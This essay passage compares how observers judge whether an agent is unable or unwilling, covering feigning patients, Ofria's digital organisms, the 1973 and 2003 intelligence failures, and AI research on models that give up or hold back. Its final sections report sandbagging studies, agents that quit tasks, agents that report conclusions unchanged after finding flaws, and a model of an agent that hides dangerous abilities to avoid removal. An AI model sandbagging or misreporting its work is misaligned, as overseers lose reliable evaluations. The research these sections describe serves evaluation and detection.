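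The likelihood of feigning also depends on where the observer meets the patient. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* (2026) accepts that deliberate exaggeration may be more common in legal cases than in ordinary clinics. A court should therefore assign feigning a higher prior probability than a hospital doctor would, but Hoover's sign does not raise that probability further.

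Functional weakness also makes secret observation harder to interpret. A single video of a patient walking normally to his car does not prove that he was pretending. If his strength returns when his attention moves elsewhere, he might walk better while looking for his keys, whether or not he thinks anyone is watching. It would be stronger evidence of pretending if he repeatedly walked well when he thought he was alone and badly whenever he noticed an observer, although noticing an observer may itself draw his attention back to the leg.

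### Organisms that played dead

Sometimes an agent does perform differently when it is being tested, but the difference may not be planned. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with *digital organisms*, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run faster, and so copy itself faster.

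Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They seemed dead in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

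He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds continued to rise because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only sometimes. A mutant that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. If it passed, it returned to the population and could use the task to copy itself faster.

This behaviour matches the table's prediction for an agent that is holding back on purpose, but no organism had worked out what the test was for. Mutations arose at random, and the system deleted organisms that revealed their speed in the test. Fast organisms that happened to stop during the test survived and left descendants that did the same, so Ofria had unintentionally bred organisms that could pass it.

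The test of intention from the poisoned water tank shows how Ofria's first organisms differ from a planner. A planner that was playing dead to avoid deletion would have no reason to keep pretending if it learned that Ofria no longer deleted fast organisms. His first organisms would presumably have kept stopping whenever they met the familiar inputs, until new mutations changed them.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself over the generations, instead of measuring speed in a separate test. He deleted any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

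## Why did observers misjudge Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 2003?

Ofria could change his test and watch the organisms again, but a government usually has to judge a rival by what it happens to do. In 1973 Israel watched Egypt prepare for war and wrongly concluded that Egypt would not attack. Before 2003 the United States watched Iraq obstruct weapons inspectors and wrongly concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons.

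### Egypt and the missing aircraft

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967. On 6 October 1973, the holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. Israeli military intelligence had warned of war only at 4:30 that morning and expected it to begin at 6 p.m.

The Agranat Commission (1974), an official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on an assumption known as "the conception". This held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) adds that analysts also expected Egypt to wait for Scud missiles. The table shows how the main evidence looked to someone who accepted the conception, and how else one could explain it.

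| Evidence | Reading that fits the conception | Reading that fits a coming attack |
|---|---|---|
| July 1972: Egypt expels thousands of Soviet military advisers | Egypt has weakened itself | Egypt wants to act without Soviet restraint |
| Egypt still lacks long-range aircraft | It will wait for them | It plans an advance too short to need them |
| Spring 1973: Egypt mobilises but does not attack | It was bluffing or training | It was rehearsing, or postponed the attack |
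| Early October: forces of unprecedented size face Israel on both fronts | Egypt is holding an exercise and Syria fears an Israeli attack | They are about to attack together |
| 4–5 October: the Soviet Union flies its personnel's families out of both countries | The Soviets have quarrelled with their hosts again, or fear an Israeli attack | The Soviets know that war is coming |

Some of this evidence was ambiguous when it arrived. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, expelled Soviet military advisers in 1972. He later wrote in his memoirs that he could not have gone to war with them still in the country, though he had reason to present the expulsion as foresight. He had also been quarrelling with the Soviet Union over arms deliveries, and an observer at the time had no good way to tell which motive mattered more.

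Israeli analysts were roughly right about what Egypt's forces could do, but their worst mistake was about Egypt's goal. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* describes their "conception" as the belief that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Egypt could not expect to retake Sinai by force, but Sadat aimed only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land on the far side and force Israel to negotiate. Anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could protect an advance of that size.

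The Israeli research institute JISS recommends that any assessment of a rival's intentions state what would disprove it. The conception met this standard, because it would have been disproved if Egypt had received the weapons it lacked. But this test concerned only Egypt's equipment, so an analyst who trusted the conception could explain away anything that happened along the canal.

Egypt may also have been receiving the equipment. Reader's notes on the website Hypothesis quote an account in which the Soviet Union supplied Scuds in August 1973, and Algeria and Libya sent longer-range aircraft. These notes are a weak source, but the Agranat Commission also considered the conception obsolete by the time of the war.

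### Why false alarms made the next warning weaker

An army that mobilises and then goes home may be unable to fight, may see no point in fighting, or may be holding back for now. Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973, although its head of military intelligence thought war unlikely. When no attack came, he appeared to have been right.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the next warning. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 5%, and Egypt would certainly mobilise before attacking. If it also mobilises in one peaceful month out of ten, the probability of an attack after a mobilisation is

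0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 34%.

If Egypt mobilises in half of all peaceful months, the probability is only

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

Observers were therefore right to treat mobilisation as a weaker index of war, in Jervis's sense, after several false alarms.

But earlier false alarms weaken only the kinds of evidence that were also present in them. Suppose a deployment of unprecedented size comes before 80% of attacks but accompanies only 10% of exercises. Seeing one would raise the probability of an attack from 10% to about 46%. The Agranat Commission found that the October deployments were unprecedented in size and in how they faced the front lines, yet the research department still compared them with earlier exercises.

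Analysts also had to consider that Egypt might be bluffing to gain concessions. A show of force works only if the other side notices it, so attempts to hide the preparations would have counted against a bluff, but would not have ruled out a realistic exercise. Questioning Egyptian officers might not have helped either. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of them were unaware of the attack two days beforehand, so most could have honestly said they were on an exercise.

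Israel had better sources that might have shown which explanation was right. The Commission criticised the head of military intelligence for not using additional measures available to him. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph thinks Israel's leaders put too much faith in a secret system called the "special means of collection". Silence from such a system is evidence of peace only if it was switched on and would have detected preparations for war.

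Israel could justify taking precautions without being sure of Egypt's intentions. If calling up the reserves would prevent a surprise attack from doing damage worth 20 times the cost of the call-up, the call-up is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%. Intelligence officers were still calling the probability "low" on 5 October. The Commission said that the army's chief of staff should have recommended extensive mobilisation that morning even if the enemy's intentions remained unclear. He was relying on a promise from military intelligence that it would always give enough warning, and the Commission found no grounds for that promise.

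Some writers think the Commission was too harsh. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) argues that it separated the real warnings from the misleading ones more easily than anyone could have at the time. Amir Oren's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, goes further. It rejects the conception as an explanation because governments always need working assumptions. Hindsight probably makes the spring of 1973 look clearer than it was. That defence is weaker for the first days of October, when much of the evidence no longer resembled the earlier alarms.

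### What Iraq was trying to hide

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors verify that it had. Economic sanctions would remain until the Council agreed to lift them. In a lecture, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explains that Iraqi scientists wanted to admit everything, but Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel overruled them, and Iraq declared only what it thought outsiders already knew.

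That summer, inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment for making nuclear weapons. Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological weapons that it had not declared. It destroyed them in secret, along with much of the evidence that they had existed. Iraqi officials later said they had feared that admitting to more weapons would provoke an attack.

In October 1991 the CIA considered two explanations for Iraq's behaviour. It judged that Iraq was "almost certainly" driven more by a desire to preserve future options than by fear of revealing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible judgement at the time, but says that nobody seriously revisited it afterwards. There were at least five possible explanations for what Iraq was doing:

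| What Iraq might have been doing | Why inspectors would meet obstruction | What would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weapons | Iraq does not want them found | Inspectors with free access find stocks or working factories |
| Keeping the option to rebuild | It is protecting documents, equipment and expertise | It preserves these but makes no weapons |
| Bluffing Iran | It wants Iran to be unsure of its strength | Its leaders privately discuss the value of that doubt |
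| Hiding past crimes and lies | It fears punishment | It admits whatever inspectors can already prove |
| Trying to comply, but failing to control its staff | Officials disobey orders to cooperate | Its leaders repeat the orders and officials still hide papers |

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, led in its final stage by the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, found no large stocks of weapons. Its report, usually called the Duelfer report, supported the second and third explanations. According to its chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. RFE/RL reports that Duelfer found no written plan for this and thought Saddam had deliberately left the matter ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran.

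Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), which draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, finds no new evidence of a bluff aimed at Iran. Pauly thinks Saddam briefly kept open the option of rebuilding Iraq's weapons programmes, then hid their history because he feared more punishment. In 1998, a week before the inspectors left, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". He had less reason to deceive them than to deceive foreigners, although Braut-Hegghammer reports that even senior officials did not believe him.

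These explanations can be true together or at different times. The nuclear scientist Mahdi Obeidi, whom Pauly quotes, first thought the cover-ups were meant to save the programme. By 1993 he thought they had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure. The CIA's 1991 judgement may therefore have been partly right at the time and wrong two years later, even though Iraq's outward behaviour had changed little.

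### Why the truth did not convince anyone

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had no good choice about how much to reveal. Denial kept the sanctions in place, but each new admission made the Security Council less likely to lift them, because it proved that Iraq had lied before.

In 1995 this dilemma divided Saddam's advisers. The foreign policy chief Tariq Aziz wanted to admit that Iraq had made biological weapons, but Hussein Kamel warned that this would reopen every other file. They compromised by admitting that Iraq had produced the agents but denying that it had ever put them into weapons, which few people were likely to believe.

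A month later Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq did not know what he would reveal, so it gave inspectors boxes of hidden documents, which it had moved to his chicken farm to make him look responsible. The CIA later judged the handover a genuine attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden. At the time, sceptics on the Security Council took it as proof that Iraq was always hiding something. Their suspicion had some basis, because a government that still had secret weapons might also have given up whatever a defector could expose.

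Iraq made the problem worse by destroying weapons in secret in 1991, because inspectors wanted to account for every warhead and Iraq could no longer prove how many it had burned or buried. Even complete disclosure might not have ended the sanctions. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

Even when Saddam ordered cooperation, officials did not always obey. Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers spending hours pleading with their staff to help the inspectors. Some employees hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or expecting the government to fall. Pauly thinks her account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, since the United States also failed to offer a believable reward. The two explanations are compatible, because an official who doubts that honesty will help has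 less reason to risk it.

By late 2002 Iraq was trying to remove anything that might justify an invasion. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes intercepted orders to remove all traces of earlier weapons programmes. Western analysts thought Iraq was hiding evidence of current ones. A government would give the same orders in either case, so analysts could not tell from the orders which was true.

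### Which mistakes were avoidable?

Analysts could reasonably suspect a government they had repeatedly caught lying. They had also made the opposite mistake before 1991, when they thought Iraq was much further from a nuclear weapon than it was (Pollack, *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*). But they could have avoided at least two errors of reasoning.

Observers may have counted the same evidence many times. Suppose an act of obstruction is twice as likely if Iraq has weapons, and an observer initially puts the probability of weapons at 50%. One such act raises it to 67%, and ten independent acts would raise it to 99.9%. But if a single habit of secrecy produced all ten, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

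Some observers also treated both openness and obstruction as evidence for the same conclusion. By Bayes' rule, if refusing to hand over documents is evidence of hidden weapons, handing them over must be evidence against hidden weapons. The documents may still contain something alarming, as those of 1995 did about Iraq's past. According to the CIA's own review, quoted in Time, "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness seemed to confirm that Iraq could conceal its programmes. The CIA also concedes in the review, in a sentence quoted by PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), that analysts spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed.

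President Bush later wondered why Saddam, if he had no weapons, would risk a war he was almost sure to lose. In asking this, Bush assumed that Saddam thought he could prevent the war by proving he had none. Pauly's sources suggest that many Iraqi officials expected an invasion whatever they did. One told the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, in February 2003 that the invasion was "a done deal". As with the food trucks, an observer who gets an agent's beliefs wrong can draw the wrong conclusion from its choices.

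Better evidence was also available. Kamel, who was in a position to know, told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. In late 2002 Iraq readmitted inspectors and told its officials to let them in even without Iraqi escorts. PBS (2004) reports that Duelfer called the readmission a "key indicator" that there were no large stockpiles. The readmission was not conclusive, since a government confident of its hiding places might have done the same. But every search that followed a good lead and found nothing would have made it less likely that Iraq had weapons. Blix thought Iraq's proposals for resolving the remaining questions could have worked within months.

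Other questions could not be answered. Nobody could establish exactly how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991, and inspections could not show what Saddam would do after sanctions ended, because that situation never arose. The official US WMD Commission also stressed that analysts could not analyse data they did not have. Analysts could have reported that uncertainty, but doing so might not have prevented the war. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded to stop a *suspected* nuclear programme. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes another group of scholars who think the main aim was to preserve and extend American dominance.

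### Do leaders and intelligence services look at different things?

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her 2013 article covers three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, American views of it in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She compares three theories:

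- Observers look at changes in the rival's military strength.
- Observers look at costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
- Different observers look at different things. Leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid information, especially personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the rival's weapons and forces.

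Yarhi-Milo calls the third theory *selective attention*. To test the theories, she checked when each group changed its mind and what reasons it gave. For example, an arms treaty should reassure observers who care about military strength when it leads to actual cuts, and those who care about costly actions as soon as it is signed.

In 1979, during Carter's presidency, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear forces and then invaded Afghanistan, while its military strength continued to grow. An observer who gave most weight to the treaty could reach a very different view of Soviet intentions from one who gave most weight to the invasion or to missile counts.

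Yarhi-Milo concludes that selective attention fits the three cases best. A summary of her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes the support for this theory as strong and for the other two as mixed. Israel's focus on Egypt's aircraft in 1973 looks like another example of an intelligence service judging intentions by equipment. The CIA's view of Iraq fits this pattern less well because it depended heavily on how Iraq behaved towards inspectors.

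There are several reasons to be cautious about her conclusion. She says the intelligence assessments in the Carter case fit the military-strength theory as well as her own, so they cannot show which theory is better. All three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic governments. Her theory can predict which leaders are more likely to change their minds, but not when. "Vivid" is also a flexible word, so a researcher who already knows what changed a leader's mind may find it easy to call that information vivid. The reasons people recorded also may not have been the ones that persuaded them.

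Yarhi-Milo also leaves open whether the observers were right, because that would require knowing what Soviet and German leaders intended. So her findings cannot show whether a leader who trusts a face-to-face meeting judges a rival's intentions more or less accurately than an analyst who counts its tanks.

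## When an AI model fails or stops early, is it unable or not trying?

Researchers can rerun an AI model as often as they like with one fact changed, which nobody could do with the months before the invasion of Iraq. They still disagree about why models fail. In June 2025 a team at Apple started one such dispute by testing AI models on well-known puzzles.

### The puzzles that models stopped solving

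Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same method works for any number of discs, so the researchers could lengthen the puzzle without changing its rules.

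The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to about zero. The researchers also counted the *tokens* (words and word fragments) in each chain of thought. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how well such models can reason, but it also looks like giving up. In another experiment, they gave the models the solution method, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same point, so finding the method was not their only problem. They may have been unable to follow it reliably for so many moves, or may not have been trying to.

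Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had counted choosing to stop as being unable to continue. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Lawsen estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full answer with 12 discs but not with 13. The models failed with far fewer discs than that, and Lawsen's explanation is that they misjudged how much room they had. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, their answers were very accurate.

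Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program. Knowing a method is also different from carrying out a thousand steps of it without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper by looking at where the models made mistakes. A model that stops to save space should leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Instead, these models typically made a wrong move around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

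Even so, a wrong move does not show that the puzzle was too hard to understand. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing 255 moves in a row is 0.99²⁵⁵, or about 8%, and its chance of completing 1,023 is about 0.003%. It would solve far fewer of the longer puzzles with no change in its ability or effort. But if the error rate per move is constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves, on average, however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It may have taken less care over the longer puzzle, although chance could also explain a single comparison.

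Lawsen's clearest point was that the original test included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, and counted every one as a failure. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, but noted that models already did badly with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

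### What the retests added

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer explained such failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, so it never had to write a long answer. If length had been the only problem, the model should have solved the larger puzzles. It still failed at around eight discs, and it wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzles were too hard for it.

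When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at only four discs. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. They also kept writing long chains of thought, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for these failures.

In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. A model that uses the most tokens where it fails most is probably unable to do the task, or at least to do it reliably.

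The fall in effort on the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles is harder to interpret, because inability can cause an agent to stop trying. In Alaoui and Penta's account of reasoning in games, people stop thinking when another step is not worth the effort. A model that expects to fail, perhaps correctly, has less reason to continue. To find out whether it stopped too soon, researchers would need to make it think for longer and see whether it succeeded.

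The models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, so eight discs is not a limit on what AI can do now. But the explanations are just as hard to tell apart wherever a model fails.

### Measuring effort against ability

A low score can come from low ability or from poor use of high ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define *goal-directedness* as how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a goal that somebody has given it:

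goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than an agent acting at random.

Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement contains some random error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. When the researchers ask the model only to measure single blocks, it is accurate enough that it should be able to reach an average of 17.2 cm. Its towers actually average 16.1 cm, so its goal-directedness is

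(16.1 − 15) ÷ (17.2 − 15) = 1.1 ÷ 2.2 = 0.5.

Another model builds towers of the same height but measures so badly that 16.1 cm is the best we could expect from it. Its score is 1.1 ÷ 1.1 = 1. An observer who saw only the towers could not tell the two models apart.

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. For the two-block tower, they recorded the model's errors in measuring single blocks, then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added similar errors to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They did the same for three longer tasks.

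| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, while some actions go wrong and irrelevant text appears |
| Combined | Do all of this after first measuring the blocks |

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it.

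The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. It could evidently identify the better method and carry it out. The researchers found that confusion from the larger task's longer text did not explain the drop.

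Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did not do as well as its measured abilities allowed. So the shortfall need not be a decision to save effort that a better reason to try would reverse. A model may also fail to use an ability because nothing in the larger task prompts it to.

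### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly. They asked each model to stack 15 blocks and made the tower collapse once it reached a certain height. The model could then start again or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more readily also had higher goal-directedness on the main tasks.

Inability probably doesn't explain why the model gave up, since it had just built the tower to that height. It might have thought the tower would only fall again, as the dogs in the shock experiments might have thought jumping was useless. It might also have decided that one attempt satisfied the request. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the model that the tower now stays up, or by telling it that only a standing tower counts.

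Their main measure depends on several assumptions, including that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. If it doesn't, a failure of planning will look like a lack of effort. The researchers read the records and found that models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once could be pursuing that goal, even if the tower turns out worse. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility, since they measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Lawsen explains the Tower of Hanoi results in the same way, arguing that the models were aiming for short answers as well as correct ones.

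The measure also works only if the model tries its hardest on the separate parts. If it holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate how goal-directed it is. A model that deliberately did equally badly at everything could appear fully goal-directed.

### Looking inside the model

An agent can also try hard and choose the wrong action because it has misread its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this by testing how GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids and examining its internal activity. The model could see the whole grid, which was made up of walls and open squares, and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

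The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout, and that difficulty caused many of its mistakes.

The model also made mistakes that difficulty does not explain. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer might conclude that the model wanted the key, but it may have kept treating keys as useful in a grid where this one was not.

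The researchers examined the model's internal activity using *probes*, small programs trained to recover a particular piece of information from it. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that are wrong on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's less accurate map. Those mistakes would come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of effort.

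Reasoning also changed the information probes found in the model's activity. There was more about the layout before the model wrote its chain of thought, and more about the next move afterwards. However, a probe can find information that the model does not use, and the study covered one fairly small model in a simple world. Its method is more useful than its score, because an observer who knows roughly how the model represents the grid can judge its choices against that representation.

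### Agents that quit and agents that carry on

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, sometimes stop before they finish. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) studied how much this depends on their instructions. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which the user had left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a building. One version of the prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. Another required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information.

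| Model | Quit when told it could | Quit when told it must if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% |

Both versions used the same tasks and models, so ability cannot explain the difference between the columns. A few sentences in the prompt made Claude 4 Sonnet abandon more than twice as many tasks. An observer who counted each abandoned task as a failure would have underestimated the model's ability.

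Quitting may still have been related to ability. Across all 12 models, the stricter instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. If so, the agents could recognise some of their own limits but acted on this only when told to. The inference also depends on how accurately another language model scored the agents.

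An agent that rarely quits may still be careful. GPT-5 hardly ever quit, but it was safer with no option to quit than most of the other models were under the strict instruction.

Newer agents more often carry on when they should not than stop too early. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and examined all 800 runs. In 82.5% of them, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and then reported its conclusion unchanged. Stopping too early was much rarer, making up about 3% of all recorded failures even when combined with two other ways of failing to change a plan.

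In one run, an agent was forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need. It noticed that the simpler method it was using for comparison was broken. One line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it broken and opened its summary with a claim that depended on that method. The agent was able to find the flaw, and it could probably have made such a small repair too.

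Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a habit of checking their work and acting on what they find. But the setup did not require an agent to revise its report after reviewing it, and the agent may have treated the review as one more section to write. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having the software around the model refuse a report until the agent has corrected either the result or the claim. This would also be a good test of ability, because an agent that then fixed the flaw would have been able to fix it earlier.

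Another agent had six problems to solve and was graded on its average score. One score was −12.1, far worse than the others, and the agent identified it as the main reason its average was low. It tried once to improve that score, failed, wrote that the data limited what was possible, and turned to a problem it had already done well on. Raising its score there from 0.38 to 0.79 improved the average by only 0.07.

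Moving on was sensible if the agent was right about the data; otherwise, it gave up because it falsely believed more work would be useless. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the run, but they could give the agent a small improvement on the hard problem and see whether it went back to work on it.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because another AI agent classified the failures. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs, but the researchers consider the labels about self-review and changes of plan less reliable than the rest. The 82.5% figure depends on labels of this kind.

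### Looking for models that hold back on purpose

An agent that measures a block only once gains little by seeming unable to measure. A model in a safety test may have more to gain, since its developers might restrict or retrain it if it shows dangerous abilities. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note that leading models can already imitate weaker ones, and that some have schemed in scenarios designed to invite it.

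A forced-choice test can expose a person who hides knowledge by avoiding the right answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this method on three small language models. The test had 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would get 10% right. Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers across the three models. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker.

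None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance under that instruction. The lowest score was 15.6%. The results for economics show why:

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

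Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. The last column shows that they could avoid right answers, but they did not treat "underperform" as an instruction to do so. Llama did worse when told to underperform, but not by avoiding right answers. Across the four subjects, it chose E or F, two of the ten answer letters, for 58% of its answers. On physics questions whose right answer was E, it scored about 33 percentage points higher than under normal instructions.

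A score well below chance would still suggest that Llama was failing on purpose, but a higher score did not show that it was trying. The same is true when people are tested for feigned memory loss.

The questions always listed their answers in the same order, so Llama might have been drawn to something about the answers that tended to appear under E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the test with the answers moved to different letters. Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% in the new one. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4% when the correct answer was A.

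An unusual preference for certain letters could therefore be a sign of underperformance, but it is not yet a dependable one. On individual questions, Llama repeated the same letter after the change only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation. Only one small model showed the pattern, and it was following an explicit instruction. Nobody knows how often other stressful prompts would produce the same preference in a model that was trying. Larger models might also underperform in a way that depends on the content of the answers.

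Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also make small random changes to them and see whether the model's scores improve. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which such changes raised the scores of models that were holding back. The changes should rarely help a model that lacks the ability, but they can help one that has it if they disrupt the holding back more than the ability.

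### A statistical test for holding back

Dyer and colleagues asked what an observer could infer from test scores alone. They began with a mathematical model of an agent that wants to do dangerous things and knows how its evaluation works. The agent completes 50 tasks, and each response gets a danger score between 0 and 90. If the total reaches a fixed limit, its developers remove it and it ends with nothing. If the total stays below the limit, the agent is free to act as it likes for a number of further steps. Its favourite action is worth 78.4 points per step on average, so it chooses the policy with the highest value of

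expected score during the test + (chance of staying below the limit × further steps × 78.4),

where the score during the test counts as zero if the developers remove it. With 100 further steps, staying below the limit is worth 7,840 points. If the limit is 100, the agent has far more to gain by seeming harmless than by scoring well in the test.

The observer has to distinguish an agent that is holding back from an incompetent one, which always takes the least dangerous action and scores 0 on 95% of tasks. The test divides the probability of the observed scores if the agent is incompetent by their probability if it is holding back. This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, without the priors.

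Suppose the limit is a lenient 1,000. An agent that is holding back can then begin with several turns of its favourite action, which scores 90 about 75% of the time. The incompetent agent scores 90 1% of the time. A score of 90 on the first task is therefore 75 times as likely from the agent that is holding back, and two in a row are 5,625 times as likely.

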